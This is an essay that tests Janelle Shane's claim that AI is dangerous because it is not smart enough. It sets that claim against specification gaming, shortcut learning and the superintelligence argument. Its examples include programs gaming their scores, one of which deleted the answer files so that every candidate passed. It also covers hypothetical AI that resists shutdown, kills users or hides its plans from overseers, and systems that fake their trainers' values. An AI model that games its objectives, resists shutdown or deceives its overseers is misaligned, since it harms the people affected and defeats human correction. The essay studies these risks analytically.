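# Janelle Shane's Claim That the Danger of AI Is That It Is Not Smart Enough

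## What Shane said and what she meant

Janelle Shane is a laser scientist in Boulder, Colorado, who also writes about artificial intelligence (AI). She has blogged about AI programs since 2016, according to Scientific American's *Please Don't Ask AI If Something Is Poisonous*. Her blog, AI Weirdness, is mostly comedy. "My goal is humor," she told UC San Diego in 2017. She gives a program an odd job, such as naming guinea pigs or inventing recipes, and posts the results.

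She turned this material into a book for general readers, *You Look Like a Thing and I Love You*, in November 2019. The title is a pickup line that one of her programs wrote. In the introduction, part of which Outlook Business printed as *The weird world of AI*, Shane sets out five "Principles of AI Weirdness". The first is that the danger of artificial intelligence "is not that it's too smart but that it's not smart enough".

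The slogan seems to contradict the well-known worry that people will one day build a superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all intellectual tasks, and lose control of it. How much the two conflict depends on what Shane meant by "AI" and, even more, by "smart".

### The AI she was writing about

People use "AI" to mean film robots, chatbots that match a question to a stock answer, and sometimes underpaid humans who type the answers themselves. In the first chapter of *You Look Like a Thing and I Love You*, Shane uses it only for machine learning, as most programmers do.

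Shane uses knock-knock jokes to explain how machine learning differs from traditional programming. In a traditional joke program, the programmer writes every rule, working out the joke's formula and supplying lists of names and punchlines to fill it in. Shane instead gave a machine learning program a collection of existing jokes and had it predict them letter by letter. After each round, the program compared its predictions with the real jokes and adjusted its internal settings to predict a little better next time. Its first guesses were random. It then produced pages of the letter k and spaces, which were right some of the time. Within minutes it was opening every joke with "Knock Knock / Who's There?", and for a while it ended every joke with the same punchline, taken from a joke about a cow with no lips.

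The jokes are the training data. The objective is the score that training pushes up, which here measures how well the program's guesses match the real text. People choose the training data and the objective, but not the rules that the program ends up with. Often nobody can read those rules, because they consist of a tangle of small numerical adjustments. The objective may also differ from what its makers want, as it did for Shane, who wanted jokes but used an objective that rewarded likely letters.

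Her best-known illustration is a neural network she trained in 2017 to invent paint colours. A neural network is a program built of many simple arithmetic units whose connections change during training. She gave hers about 7,700 Sherwin-Williams colours, each with its name and the three numbers that set its mix of red, green and blue. Her AI Weirdness post *New paint colors invented by neural network* describes the training stage by stage. At the first checkpoint, the network produced valid colours with garbled names. At the second, it could spell "green" and "gray" but put them on the wrong colours. By the end, it matched a few basic words, such as "white" and "red", to the right colours, though not reliably.

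The program's new paint names included Sudden Pine, Burf Pink, Turdly and Suffer. Shane (2019) explained the result in her TED talk, *The danger of AI is weirder than you think*. She thought she was asking for attractive names, but she had actually asked the program to imitate the letter combinations on the list she gave it. The program's "entire world is the data that I gave it," she said. That data didn't include what the words meant or which words were unsuitable for paint.

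A system of this sort is narrow AI, meaning it does one kind of task and has no general knowledge of the world. Some of the systems Shane used in 2019 had already been trained on more varied text. For her interview in Science Friday's *For Better Or Weirder* (2019), she gave a couple of hundred of the radio programme's past topics to a network that OpenAI had trained on a huge quantity of internet text. This time the network produced real words, in topics such as "big cows", "spider buster" and "vaporize shoes". Shane attributed the remaining oddness to a simple system having too little context for a complicated world.

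### The other four principles

Shane's second principle is that AI has "the approximate brainpower of a worm", a comparison based roughly on neuron counts. The networks in her own experiments had about as many artificial neurons as a worm has real ones, and the most powerful networks of the time had only enough to exceed a honeybee's count, according to the book-club guide Next Big Idea Club's *You Look Like a Thing and I Love You*. Shane thought even this comparison overstated AI's brainpower. In a 2020 interview, Penumbric's *Data, Bias, and ... Giraffes*, she said that one human neuron is more like several artificial ones put together, and that it also uses chemical signalling that nobody yet understands.

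The third principle is that AI doesn't really understand the problem people want it to solve. The fourth is that it will do exactly what they tell it to anyway, or at least try. The fifth is that it will take the path of least resistance. Those pages of k's and spaces are a small example of the fifth, since they were an easy way to be occasionally right without producing anything close to a joke.

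Shane's argument rests mostly on the link between not understanding a request and obeying it. A person who gets a badly worded request usually works out what the other person wants, or asks. Shane said in Gizmodo's *What Makes AI So Weird, Good, and Evil* that an AI "isn't smart enough to understand" the request, so it may solve the wrong problem altogether. The typical failure in her book is therefore a program that succeeds, with little effort, at a task nobody wanted done.

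### Ability and instructions

Shane gave her TED talk in April 2019, as she noted on AI Weirdness, about seven months before the book came out. The transcript does not contain the slogan. She said instead that the danger is that AI will "do exactly what we ask it to do", not that it will rebel against people. Her examples were a robot that falls over instead of walking, a fish detector that looks for fingers, a car that failed to brake for a truck, and a résumé sorter that marked down women.

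The two sentences are different claims, though they sound alike and Shane probably thought of them as one. In the book, she claims that the system lacks something a smarter system would have. In the talk, she claims that the system carries out the instructions it was given, and that those instructions were wrong. Better AI would fix the problem if it were only a lack of ability, but a more capable system might just carry out wrong instructions more thoroughly.

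Shane did mention AI's limited ability twice in the talk. She said real AI is "not nearly smart enough" to have goals of its own, which is why it won't rebel. She also said AI, with its "tiny little worm brain", doesn't grasp what people are trying to ask, which is why it can't catch a bad instruction.

The book contains the same mixture. Shane lists four warning signs of an AI disaster, using the example of a start-up that screens job candidates. One sign is that the problem is too hard, which is plainly a matter of ability. Another is that the designers have misidentified the problem: they want the best candidates but are training the program to find people who resemble those whom managers liked before. She also warns of shortcuts in the data, which a program takes because it lacks the understanding to avoid them. Her last sign is flawed data. Greater skill at imitation would make a program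 trained on flawed decisions worse because, as Shane observes, "perfect success" at imitating the people who made those decisions means imitating their flaws as well.

### Three senses of "smart"

"Smart" in the slogan can mean skilled at a task, able to understand what people mean, including what they leave unsaid, or having aims of one's own, as robots in films do. By the first measure, some AI of 2019 was already ahead of people. Shane told Science Friday that programs for chess and Go found strategies that astonished human players, while folding laundry was much harder for AI. Her rule of thumb was that the narrower an AI's problem is, the smarter the AI seems.

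Shane uses "too smart" to mean that an AI has its own aims, and "not smart enough" mainly to mean that it lacks understanding. She told the technology site Slashdot in November 2019 that for the foreseeable future nobody has to worry about AI "being smart enough to have its own thoughts and goals" (*The Dangers of 'Black Box' AI*). Neither half of the slogan has much to do with skill at a task, so it is hard to use against the worry about superintelligence, which is about skill across nearly every task.

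Shane writes that stories in which AI refuses orders or decides to kill everyone assume critical thinking and a humanlike understanding of the world, and she expected AI to have neither for the foreseeable future. She borrows the machine-learning researcher Andrew Ng's comparison of worrying about an AI takeover to worrying about overcrowding on Mars. On this view, a machine has to understand the world before it can have aims worth fearing, so a program that represents a pedestrian only as a collection of lines and textures can't wish pedestrians harm.

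That seems right about rebellion, but it leaves open whether a system with no hostility toward people could do great damage while very skillfully pursuing an objective they gave it.

### The harms she had in mind

A program with the brain of a worm is harmless until somebody relies on it. Shane made this point in the same comment to Slashdot, where she said the danger is that "we think that AI is smarter than it is" and trust its decisions too much. On this account, the danger comes from people overestimating what a system can do, and they bear a good part of the blame.

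The cases in Shane's introduction fit that description. Companies and courts were using algorithms to decide on parole, loans and job applications, and the algorithms could be as prejudiced as the humans they were supposed to replace, sometimes more so. YouTube's recommendations led viewers in a few clicks from mainstream news to conspiracy theories. A small sticker could make an image-recognition program label a gun as a toaster. One master fingerprint could fool a low-security reader more than 77 percent of the time.

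In the Penumbric interview, Shane said that people trust such systems partly because "AI" has two meanings in current use. Somebody who hears that an AI decides who gets a loan may picture the superhuman machine of science fiction and assume that it chose well. The actual system, she said, is more like a spreadsheet that weighs some variables, may be completely wrong, and cannot detect whether it is copying biased human decisions. Companies add to the confusion by advertising a system as unbiased because its data doesn't include race, when ZIP codes can supply much the same information. The Next Big Idea Club guide calls the assumption that a result must be impartial because a machine produced it "bias laundering".

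Overselling also includes claiming to have AI where there is none. The Christian Science Monitor's *Artificial Intelligence still has a long way to go* includes a figure from the book that an estimated 40 percent of European start-ups claiming to develop AI in 2019 used none. Shane told Penumbric about lectures where people worried about the rights of a humanoid robot that its makers regarded as a scripted puppet. The remedies she proposed were modest: examining a system's decisions, running statistics on them to look for bias and glitches, and asking whether anybody should build the system at all.

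### Her forecast

When the host of Science Friday asked Shane about AI that outsmarts people and takes over, she sided with researchers who did not expect it in our lifetimes. "Probably not even close," she said, though she allowed a "maybe someday". A year later she told Penumbric that she expected "the real simple AI for the foreseeable future". Some people thought human-level AI might be a few years off, but she was more inclined to say many decades, or many hundreds of years.

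One reason Shane gave was that people underrate brains when they compare counts of real and artificial neurons. Another was that they misjudge which tasks are hard. Chess looks difficult because highly educated people play it, and answering the phone looks easy because it pays badly, yet computers had mastered chess and were still bad at answering the phone. The field had also been through several rounds of optimism and disappointment. She expected a better toolbox of specialised programs, still under human supervision, and thought a master program to coordinate them would be hard to build. She was relieved, because she thought it would be wrong to create a self-aware machine for profit or study.

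The slogan could hold even if the forecast is wrong, because human-level AI could arrive early and still do the wrong thing if somebody asked for the wrong thing. Shane had tried to write a book that would stay relevant through the next few years of progress. She told Gizmodo that 2017, when she started writing, was already "ages ago in the world of AI", so she looked for behaviour that had persisted since the field's earlier days. Programs in the 1990s had found ways to exploit errors in their simulations, and newer ones were still doing it.

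### How readers took it

Reviewers enjoyed *You Look Like a Thing and I Love You*. Margaret Harris of *Physics World* called it "deft, informative, and often screamingly funny", as quoted on the publisher's page for the book. The reviewer for *The Christian Science Monitor* found it "comforting" because Shane had argued convincingly that AI would not take jobs in the near future. But Gretchen McCulloch, who wrote *Because Internet*, warns readers worried about AI that the book "may not exactly reassure you", in an endorsement on Shane's page *You Look Like A Thing*.

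The Next Big Idea Club guide goes furthest, giving Shane's answer to whether AI is a threat to human civilisation as a resounding "no" and presenting the slogan as her conclusion. Her own denials in 2019 and 2020 were narrower because, unlike the slogan, they were limited to "the foreseeable future" or "our lifetimes".

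## How a system does what it was asked and not what was wanted

Most of the failures Shane describes are of two kinds. In specification gaming, a system scores well on its stated objective by doing something its makers did not want. In shortcut learning, it relies on a feature that correlates with the right answer in the training data but has no real connection to it. The two look alike from outside because in both cases the system does well on its test and badly at the job. But they call for different remedies, and greater intelligence helps much more with shortcut learning than with specification gaming.

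### The tower that falls over the line

In *The danger of AI is weirder than you think*, Shane imagines giving an AI a pile of robot parts and the goal of getting from Point A to Point B. Nobody tells it to build legs, so it looks for a solution by trial and error. She says it tends to build a tower that topples over and lands at Point B.

Suppose a program designs robots and scores each one by how many metres any part of it gets from the start within ten seconds. An early walking robot stumbles 2 metres, while a 5-metre tower tips over and its top lands 5 metres away. The program keeps the tower because it scores higher, and from then on it gains more by adding height than by improving legs. If the makers forbid anything taller than 1 metre, the falling tower scores 1 and the walker scores 2, so the program starts to improve the robot's walking.

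Suppose the program is far better at searching for designs. It might find a way of walking that covers 8 metres, which beats the 5-metre tower. But without a height limit, the same search could find a 20-metre tower. Extra skill raises the score by either route, and which route wins depends on the limits people set. Walking wins here because of the height limit, which somebody has to think of, probably after seeing the tower.

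### Simulated creatures and redesigned legs

Researchers have seen real versions of this many times. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects stories from people who breed programs and simulated creatures by copying the best scorers with random changes, testing the copies, and repeating.

In work from 1994, Karl Sims bred creatures made of connected blocks in a simulated world with gravity and friction. He scored them on their average speed over the ground during lives of ten simulated seconds. Sims hoped for limbs or snakelike movement but got tall, rigid creatures that fell over, some somersaulting to go further. The fix was to let each creature settle before scoring began, so that it could no longer use the energy stored in its height.

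A repair like this can leave another loophole open. Peter Krcah wanted creatures that jumped, and first scored them on the greatest height their centre of gravity reached. Some jumped, but others were tall towers that never moved. Krcah then measured how far from the ground each creature got the block that had started out lowest. Some creatures now seemed to jump nearly ten times as well, but they were long poles with a heavy "head", and they kicked off, fell head first and swung their feet into the air.

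Other creatures exploited errors in the simulated physics. Sims's simulator calculated movement in small time steps, and its errors built up when a creature moved very fast. Some swimmers twitched small body parts rapidly, and the accumulated error propelled them through the water at high speed. In a later simulator, which Nick Cheney and colleagues used for soft robots, creatures with fewer cells got longer time steps. The breeding process produced tiny creatures whose undersides sank into the ground between one step and the next. The simulator pushed them back out, which added energy that made them vibrate across the floor.

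The same thing happens with programs that have no body. GenProg, a program that evolves repairs to faulty software, once had to fix a sorting program. The test checked whether the output was in order, and GenProg's solution always returned an empty list, which passed because it had nothing out of order. In another experiment, a candidate program deleted the files containing the correct answers, and the test then gave every candidate a perfect score.

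Lehman and colleagues chose their stories from 90 submissions as a "greatest hits" collection. These first-hand accounts show that such things happen, but not how often. Lehman and colleagues judge from experience that the most common surprise in the field is probably a mismatch between what researchers meant to select and what they actually selected.

In her talk, Shane showed an experiment from David Ha's *Reinforcement Learning for Improving Agent Design* (2018), in which a program redesigned a simulated robot's legs while it learned to walk on them. Over ten runs, the average score of a two-legged robot on a difficult obstacle course rose from 300 to 326 when the program could alter the legs. A four-legged robot on flat ground improved much more, from 3,139 to 5,267.

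Shane told her audience that Ha had to set "very, very strict limits" on the size of the legs. The limits were looser than that, since the program could shrink or enlarge each dimension by up to 75 percent, but she was right about their purpose. Ha warns that the method may produce unrealistic designs without them, and when he loosened them, the program generated an extremely tall walker that reached the exit by falling over.

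Maximizing only the score was useful when the score matched what Ha wanted. He added a bonus for small legs, and on an easier course the program cut the legs to 8 percent of their original area and still passed.

More skill at the task probably wouldn't have prevented the falling towers or the empty list, because a more skilful search would tend to find the loopholes sooner. Shane mostly uses "intelligence" to mean understanding what people want, and it is less clear whether that would have helped. A program that knew Sims wanted walking would still have scored higher by falling, and the training would still have kept whatever scored higher. Understanding helps only if something makes the system act on it, such as an objective that rewards doing what people meant. Shane's slogan leaves out that condition. The repairs that worked came from people who looked at the result and changed the score,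 the simulator or the limits.

### Fingers, hospital tokens and rulers

Shortcuts come from patterns in the data. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) defines them as decision rules that do well on standard tests but fail under harder conditions, such as those of the real world. Its simplest example is a network that learns to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement. When the researchers moved the shapes around, it did no better than random guessing, because it had learned where stars appear but nothing useful about what they look like.

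A standard test could not have exposed this. Researchers usually split one collection of examples at random into training and test sets, so an accidental pattern in the collection turns up in both. In this case, position and shape both gave the right answer, and so did counting white pixels, because the moons were smaller. Nothing in the training pictures showed that people had shape in mind. To tell these rules apart, researchers have to test the network on pictures that differ systematically from the training ones.

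A bigger dataset does not necessarily help. Geirhos and colleagues point out that even very large datasets contain systematic patterns. For example, cows usually stand on grass, so a network can get most cow pictures right by detecting grass, and then miss a cow on a beach.

Shane's example of an AI that recognised a tench, a kind of fish, by human fingers goes back to Brendel and Bethge (2019), *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*. They trained a network to label all sorts of objects in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, although the talk suggests they were building a fish detector. The network judged small patches of each picture separately so that they could see which patches influenced the label. For the tench, the most influential patches often showed fingers in front of a greenish background, because people tend to hold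 the fish up like a trophy.

That finding comes from inspecting examples and doesn't measure how often the network missed a tench with no hands in the picture. Even the version with the largest patches processed only 33 by 33 pixels at a time, about 2 percent of the picture, so it couldn't use the shape of a whole fish. It still put the right label among its first five guesses 87.6 percent of the time, so small clues were usually enough. When Brendel and Bethge covered the patches that mattered to their network, ordinary networks also became less confident in their answers. Ordinary networks therefore seem to use many of the same clues, though that doesn't establish that they use fingers to find tench.

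Geirhos and colleagues' review describes a better-documented case, in which a classifier detected pneumonia in chest X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new hospitals. It had learned to identify the hospital system with near-perfect accuracy, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan. Pneumonia was more common at some hospitals than at others, so the classifier could guess fairly well from the hospital alone.

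A popular story also describes a skin-cancer classifier that used rulers as a sign of cancer. Doctors often photograph a worrying growth beside a ruler to record its size, so rulers can be more common in pictures of cancer. The mechanism is plausible, but people usually tell the story without saying how many diagnoses the rulers changed, so it is safer to treat it as an anecdote.

### What more intelligence would change

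In the fish and pneumonia cases, the objective was roughly right, because the makers wanted correct labels and training rewarded them. "Not smart enough" is a fair description of what went wrong, since a classifier that recognized the fish itself could do just as well on the trophy photographs and better on a tench in a pond.

The slogan fits shortcut learning better than specification gaming. A fish classifier that got a perfect score everywhere, including on pictures unlike its training data, would be exactly what its makers wanted, but a perfect scorer in Sims's first experiment might still be a very tall thing falling over.

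Even there, the claim needs two qualifications. The first is that the missing intelligence has to include knowledge from outside the dataset. A learner can't work out from the star and moon pictures alone that people care about shape, however clever it is. A person guesses shape because of what they already know about stars and moons. Better data can sometimes replace this knowledge. Pictures with stars in every corner would have removed the position shortcut without making the network any smarter.

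Intelligent learners take shortcuts too. Geirhos and colleagues describe laboratory rats that seemed to distinguish the colours of a maze's walls but were smelling the paint. They also describe a student who learns a chapter by rote and does better on a multiple-choice exam than a classmate who tried to understand it. If a test rewards the shortcut, a learner who knows what the teacher wanted may still take it. Shortcut learning then becomes specification gaming, with the test as the objective.

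### Amazon's résumé sorter

Amazon's abandoned recruiting program is harder to classify. *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018), the Reuters article that first reported it, relied on five unnamed people familiar with the project. A team that began work in 2014 built 500 models for particular jobs and locations and trained them to recognise about 50,000 terms from past candidates' résumés. The models looked for patterns in résumés the company had received over ten years, most of them from men. They marked down résumés containing the word "women's" and graduates of two all-women's colleges. They also favoured verbs such as "executed" and "captured", which were more common on male engineers' résumés.

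Shane's account in the talk is close to Dastin's but simpler. She says Amazon trained the program on people it had hired, whereas Dastin describes résumés that people had submitted. She also says Amazon gave up when it discovered the discrimination. According to Dastin's sources, the company knew of the problem by 2015, edited the programs to be neutral toward those particular terms, and disbanded the team only by the start of 2017. By then the program was also often recommending unqualified people, and its results were almost random. Amazon said its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, but did not dispute that they had looked at its recommendations. The article doesn't give a measurement of how much the program marked down women's résumés.

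The near-random results look like a lack of ability, which better technology might have fixed, but the bias is a different problem. If being a man had really helped applicants in the past, signs of being a man accurately predicted past success, and a more capable model would have found more of them. Dastin's sources worried that, even after the edits, the models might find other, equally discriminatory ways to sort candidates. Amazon needed a better account of what makes a good employee, and people willing to check the rankings against it.

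### The 2016 Tesla crash

Shane's most serious example is a fatal accident in May 2016 involving Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system. In the talk, she says the driver was using it on city streets when a truck drove out in front of the car. According to her, the AI had learned to recognise trucks from behind, as they appear on highways, and apparently mistook the side of this one for a road sign.

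*Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017), the US National Transportation Safety Board's report on the crash, places it near Williston, Florida, on a rural four-lane highway with a grassy median and a speed limit of 65 miles per hour. The truck was turning left across the car's lanes, and the car went under its trailer at 74 miles per hour. Shane was wrong about the city streets but right that the driver was using Autopilot where it wasn't meant to be used. Tesla advised drivers to use it on limited-access roads, which have ramps and no crossing traffic, but this highway had intersections and private driveways.

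The car's records don't support the road-sign explanation either, since they contain no indication that the system detected any object in its path just before the crash. The NTSB concluded that the system "was not designed to, and did not," identify the crossing truck. The car's collision warning and emergency braking were meant for vehicles ahead in the same lane. This was normal at the time. Federal regulators surveyed a dozen manufacturers and several suppliers, and none said that its emergency braking through the 2016 model year was designed for crossing traffic.

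Autopilot was on for 37 minutes of the 41-minute trip. In that time it detected the driver's hands on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds and displayed a warning to hold the wheel seven times. The driver could have had up to 10.4 seconds to see the truck and respond, but neither braked nor steered. The NTSB gave the probable cause as the truck driver's failure to yield, combined with the car driver's inattention, which it attributed to overreliance on the automation. It added that Autopilot's design had contributed by allowing the driver to disengage from driving for so long.

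A car that could recognise a crossing truck might well have braked, so in the ordinary sense this one was not smart enough. But the crash isn't evidence of a learned shortcut, because the system was never designed to detect crossing traffic. An attentive driver might also have avoided the crash, and so might software that blocked Autopilot on that kind of road, a restriction the NTSB recommended that manufacturers build in. In 2019 a Tesla went under another crossing truck at Delray Beach, Florida, and its driver died. The NTSB again cited overreliance on automation, and this time it also cited Tesla's failure to limit the system to the conditions it was designed for.

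## The slogan and the argument that superintelligence is the danger

The drivers in those Tesla crashes relied on a system that could do less than they assumed. Others had turned this kind of worry into a slogan before Shane did, often in reply to people who feared superintelligence.

### Similar slogans, and an opposite one

Pedro Domingos, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Washington, came closest to Shane's wording when he said the trouble with machines is that "they're too stupid and they've already taken over the world". His department's news item, *Pedro Domingos and Dan Weld on the future of Artificial Intelligence* (UW CSE, 2015), describes this as the problem "at this stage" and adds that AI with general abilities, though a long way off, would require safeguards.

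People often quote the economist Sendhil Mullainathan as being more afraid of machine stupidity than of machine intelligence. They trace the remark to Edge's 2014 online discussion *The Myth Of AI*, in which he took part. But soon afterwards, in *We Built Them, But We Don't Understand Them* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2015), he and the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg worried about how little people understand their machines. Programmers know each step, but a machine takes billions of them. Kleinberg and Mullainathan think greater intelligence makes this part of the problem worse, because algorithms become harder to understand as they get smarter.

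The New York Times reporter Quentin Hardy blamed "artificial stupidity", by which he meant programs that pursue one task too single-mindedly. Reason's *How Artificial Stupidity Can Kill Us All* discusses his remark alongside a famous example from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, in which a very powerful computer assigned to make paper clips turns everything it can reach into them. Hardy and Bostrom describe much the same machine, but Hardy calls it stupid because it misses the point of making paper clips, while Bostrom calls it superintelligent because nobody can stop it.

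The physicist Stephen Hawking offered the opposite slogan, that the real risk "isn't malice but competence", in a Reddit question-and-answer session reprinted by Tegmark (2015) in *Hawking Reddit AMA on AI*. He was answering a teacher of AI, who had made an argument Shane could also have made: the real danger was unpredictable behaviour in unusual cases, from software that has no motives and ruthlessly optimises a function people wrote. Hawking agreed that the media misrepresent the issue, but compared humanity to an anthill in a valley that an engineer with nothing against ants wants to flood for a hydroelectric project.

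Hawking and Shane both reject the film plot in which machines come to hate people, but they disagree about what makes AI dangerous.

### Shane's argument

Shane never set out her reasoning as a formal argument, but it amounts to this:

1. The failures people have seen so far come from programs that don't understand what people want.
2. Programs that understand the world well enough to form aims of their own are a very long way off.
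3. So people should worry about weak systems that they trust too much, and not about machines taking over.

The first claim is partly right, since it fits the fish and pneumonia classifiers but not the falling towers, which came from a badly chosen score. The second is a forecast. Even if both are true, a machine with no aims of its own might still do great damage.

The conclusion also assumes that a distant danger can wait. The computer scientist Stuart Russell disputes this in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*, a 2019 article adapted from his book *Human Compatible*. If astronomers found an asteroid due to hit Earth in 2069, he points out, nobody would wait until 2068 to start work, because nobody could say how long the work would take. He also rejects Andrew Ng's comparison with overcrowding on Mars, which Shane had borrowed. Nobody plans to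 send billions of settlers to Mars, but people are spending heavily to build more capable AI. Russell thinks a better comparison is moving humanity to Mars without considering what anybody will breathe.

### The argument from superintelligence

Bostrom, Russell and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky begin with the claim that a system's capability doesn't determine its goals. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that, in principle, a system could have almost any final goal, however intelligent or unintelligent it is. Russell gives the example that making a self-driving car a better driver won't cause it to start refusing to go to addresses divisible by 17.

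They then argue that the objectives people write down are nearly always incomplete. Russell imagines a climate-control system that has to return carbon dioxide to its preindustrial level and decides to do it by getting rid of the human population. In Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), an imaginary device called the Outcome Pump resets time until events score well on whatever its user has specified. As a safeguard, it has an Emergency Regret Button, and any future in which the user presses it gets a terrible score. When a wish goes wrong and the user reaches for the button, a burning beam falls and crushes them first. Because the button is never pressed, that future gets an excellent score. The pump can do this without understanding anything, as long as it has the power to reach a high score.

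The next step in the argument is that nearly any goal is easier to reach with more resources and harder to reach if people switch the system off. Russell therefore expects a superintelligent machine to resist shutdown even if it has no fear of death, because shutdown would keep it from finishing its job. He says that people could no more "just switch it off" than they could beat the Go program AlphaGo by putting stones on the right squares, because the machine would have foreseen the attempt.

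These claims imply that a wrong objective is more dangerous in a more capable system, because that system may achieve the objective, whereas a weak one wastes its makers' time.

Some of the people who make this argument have since changed it. *The Problem* (2025) is an introduction from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded. MIRI still thinks that choosing the right goal is an unsolved problem, but it now sees a more basic one, which is that nobody knows how to put any particular goal into a system. Training selects for behaviour, and whatever produces that behaviour may be only loosely related to what the trainers wanted. MIRI compares this to evolution, which selected people for passing on their genes. It gave them a taste for sweet and fatty food, which was a good guide to nourishment until people invented junk food.

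This argument is further from Shane's than the older version was. Her fourth principle and the stories about badly worded wishes both assume a machine that does exactly what it is told. MIRI doubts that a superintelligence built with present methods would do even that.

### The hallway

Shane's own book contains an example that would fit Bostrom's argument. She imagines people using simulated evolution to design a robot that keeps others out of a dangerous hallway during a fire. The robot's best strategy is to kill everybody, because then no one can enter the hallway.

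Suppose the simulation contains a hundred people and gives a robot a better score the fewer of them enter the hallway. A robot that waves its arms lets ten through, and one that stands in the doorway lets two through. A robot that kills all hundred lets none through, so the program breeds from it.

Shane concludes that the robot isn't smart enough for the job. It doesn't understand what a fire is or why the hallway is closed. A human guard given the same clumsy instruction would know that it was meant to keep people alive.

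But the arm-waving robot knows no more about fires than the killer robot does, and its makers gave it the same score to improve. It is harmless because it can't do anything worse than wave. Strength, weapons and a more thorough search for strategies make the fatal solution available. So someone who fears superintelligence can read the same story as a warning about ability.

The makers could subtract a thousand points for every death. The robot might then lock all hundred people in a storeroom, where the smoke would reach them only after the scoring had stopped. The makers could add a rule about storerooms, and in a simulation they could keep fixing the scoring this way indefinitely, because nobody really dies. MIRI worries that they couldn't practice like this with a superintelligence, because some of the problems wouldn't appear in weaker systems, and the first serious mistake with a strong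 one might leave no chance to try again.

Now suppose the robot fully understands people but is still scored the same way. It can predict that killing everyone will horrify the fire marshal, but doing so still gets the best score. Understanding people makes the robot more dangerous, because it can also predict that the marshal will try to switch it off, which gives it a reason to hide its plan. The human guard was safe because they understood the instruction and also didn't want anyone to die, and Shane's comparison with people takes the second reason for granted.

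### Whether understanding brings caring

Some critics think this robot is impossible. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell made this objection in *We shouldn't be scared by 'Superintelligent AI'* (2019), published in the New York Times a few days before Shane's book came out. She notes that Bostrom's superintelligence is supposed to exceed the best humans even in general wisdom and social skills, yet Russell's climate machine lacks the common sense to see that removing the population is no way to fix the climate. She argues that human intelligence is tightly integrated, and that nobody can separate the reasoning from the emotions, desires and sense of self. In her view, a generally intelligent machine would develop its objectives along with its other qualities by living in human society, and nobody would "insert" them. Its common sense, values and social judgment would temper whatever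 it tried to do, because general intelligence can't exist without them.

Mitchell extends the point to the machine's supposed advantages. She cites the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who asked in 1979 whether a thinking computer would be able to add fast and answered "perhaps not". People's neurons perform elaborate calculations, but nobody can use them directly to add up a grocery bill. A thinking machine might likewise be unable to use its own circuits directly. This part of her case is weaker now, because a language model can write a short program and run it whenever it needs a sum. Her main claim about values doesn't depend on it, though she admits that she can't prove that claim either.

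The AI researcher Richard Loosemore had already argued against the idea that a machine could be intelligent enough to defeat humanity yet think that "make humans happy" permits something every human is begging it not to do. If a machine misunderstood something so simple, he argued, there would be little reason to expect it to outwit the people trying to unplug it. He anticipated the objection that he was just redefining "superintelligence" to exclude machines that make this mistake, and replied that the objection fails if there are substantive grounds for distinguishing machines that would make it from those that wouldn't.

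Rob Bensinger answered this line of thought in 2013 with a phrase that people still use, "the genie knows, but doesn't care". He agrees that a superintelligence would understand a wish, perhaps better than the person making it, but argues that it could understand the wish without trying to fulfil it. Bostrom says much the same of an AI whose goal is to make people happy. It may realise that its programmers meant something else, but doing what they meant is not its goal.

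Bensinger adds that programmers would have to write the goal into an early version of the machine, before it was intelligent enough to help them. They couldn't tell it to work out later what "friendly" means and then become friendly, because they would have to spell out that instruction too, for a system that doesn't yet understand it. If they got it slightly wrong, the machine would recognize the error once it was more intelligent, but would have no reason to correct it.

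A person can understand what someone wants without caring about it. A good con artist, for example, understands exactly what the victim wants. Understanding a desire also doesn't necessarily change it, since most people can follow the explanation of why humans like sugar and still like it afterwards.

That is enough to show that Mitchell's conclusion isn't guaranteed, but it doesn't show what a real machine would be like. Russell's reply to the roboticist Rodney Brooks has the same limit. Brooks thought that any program smart enough to subvert human society in pursuit of its goals would understand the problems it was causing. Russell answers that the program might well be aware of the problems but would have no reason to avoid them, because its goals left them out. This is correct for a machine with a fixed objective that omits something important, but Mitchell disagrees with Russell about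 where a machine's goals come from, and denies that a generally intelligent machine would be built that way.

The way people now build AI partly supports each side. Joe Carlsmith's *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* (2025) points out that current systems start by learning from a vast amount of human writing, so they have some grasp of ideas such as honesty and helpfulness very early in training. This considerably weakens Bensinger's point about timing, because trainers no longer have to define "friendly" for a machine that can't read. Carlsmith still allows that a system could understand these ideas without being motivated by them, and MIRI makes the same point about a system that gives its developers the answers they want on an ethics test.

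### Other doubts about the superintelligence argument

Someone can accept that knowing and caring are separate and still find the argument weak. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, reduces the argument to three claims: superhuman AI systems will probably be goal-directed, their goals will probably be about as bad for people as an empty universe, and such systems would probably end up in control of the future. She then looks for gaps in the argument, some of which she says can probably be filled.

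She first questions the term "goal-directed", which can describe very different systems. An ordinary thermostat pushes a room toward 68 degrees. At the other extreme, she imagines a system so devoted to 68 degrees that it buys research, influences the culture and builds a mining empire. The argument depends on systems close to that extreme, but companies may not want to buy them. Employers often prefer someone who predictably follows the rules to someone who advances the company's interests in ways nobody foresaw. If strongly goal-directed systems tend to cause expensive trouble, companies have a commercial reason to choose much less goal-directed ones.

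Grace also doubts that a small error in a machine's values would be a catastrophe, since people's values already differ. Yudkowsky has argued that leaving just one thing, such as boredom, out of a description of human values could ruin the result. Grace compares this with leaving the nose off a face. A child drawing from memory might do that, but programs that learn from photographs produce faces with noses. The hallway score looks like the child's mistake, since somebody wrote a rule and forgot to include staying alive. A robot trained on thousands of examples of good guards at work would be much less likely to miss that.

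She recognises an important exception. Training might produce a system that understands its situation and pretends to have the values its trainers want. Its real values could then be almost anything, and more examples of good behaviour wouldn't necessarily reveal them.

None of this supports Shane's slogan. Grace is hopeful because machines may become very good at learning what people value, so her reassurance depends on AI being smart.

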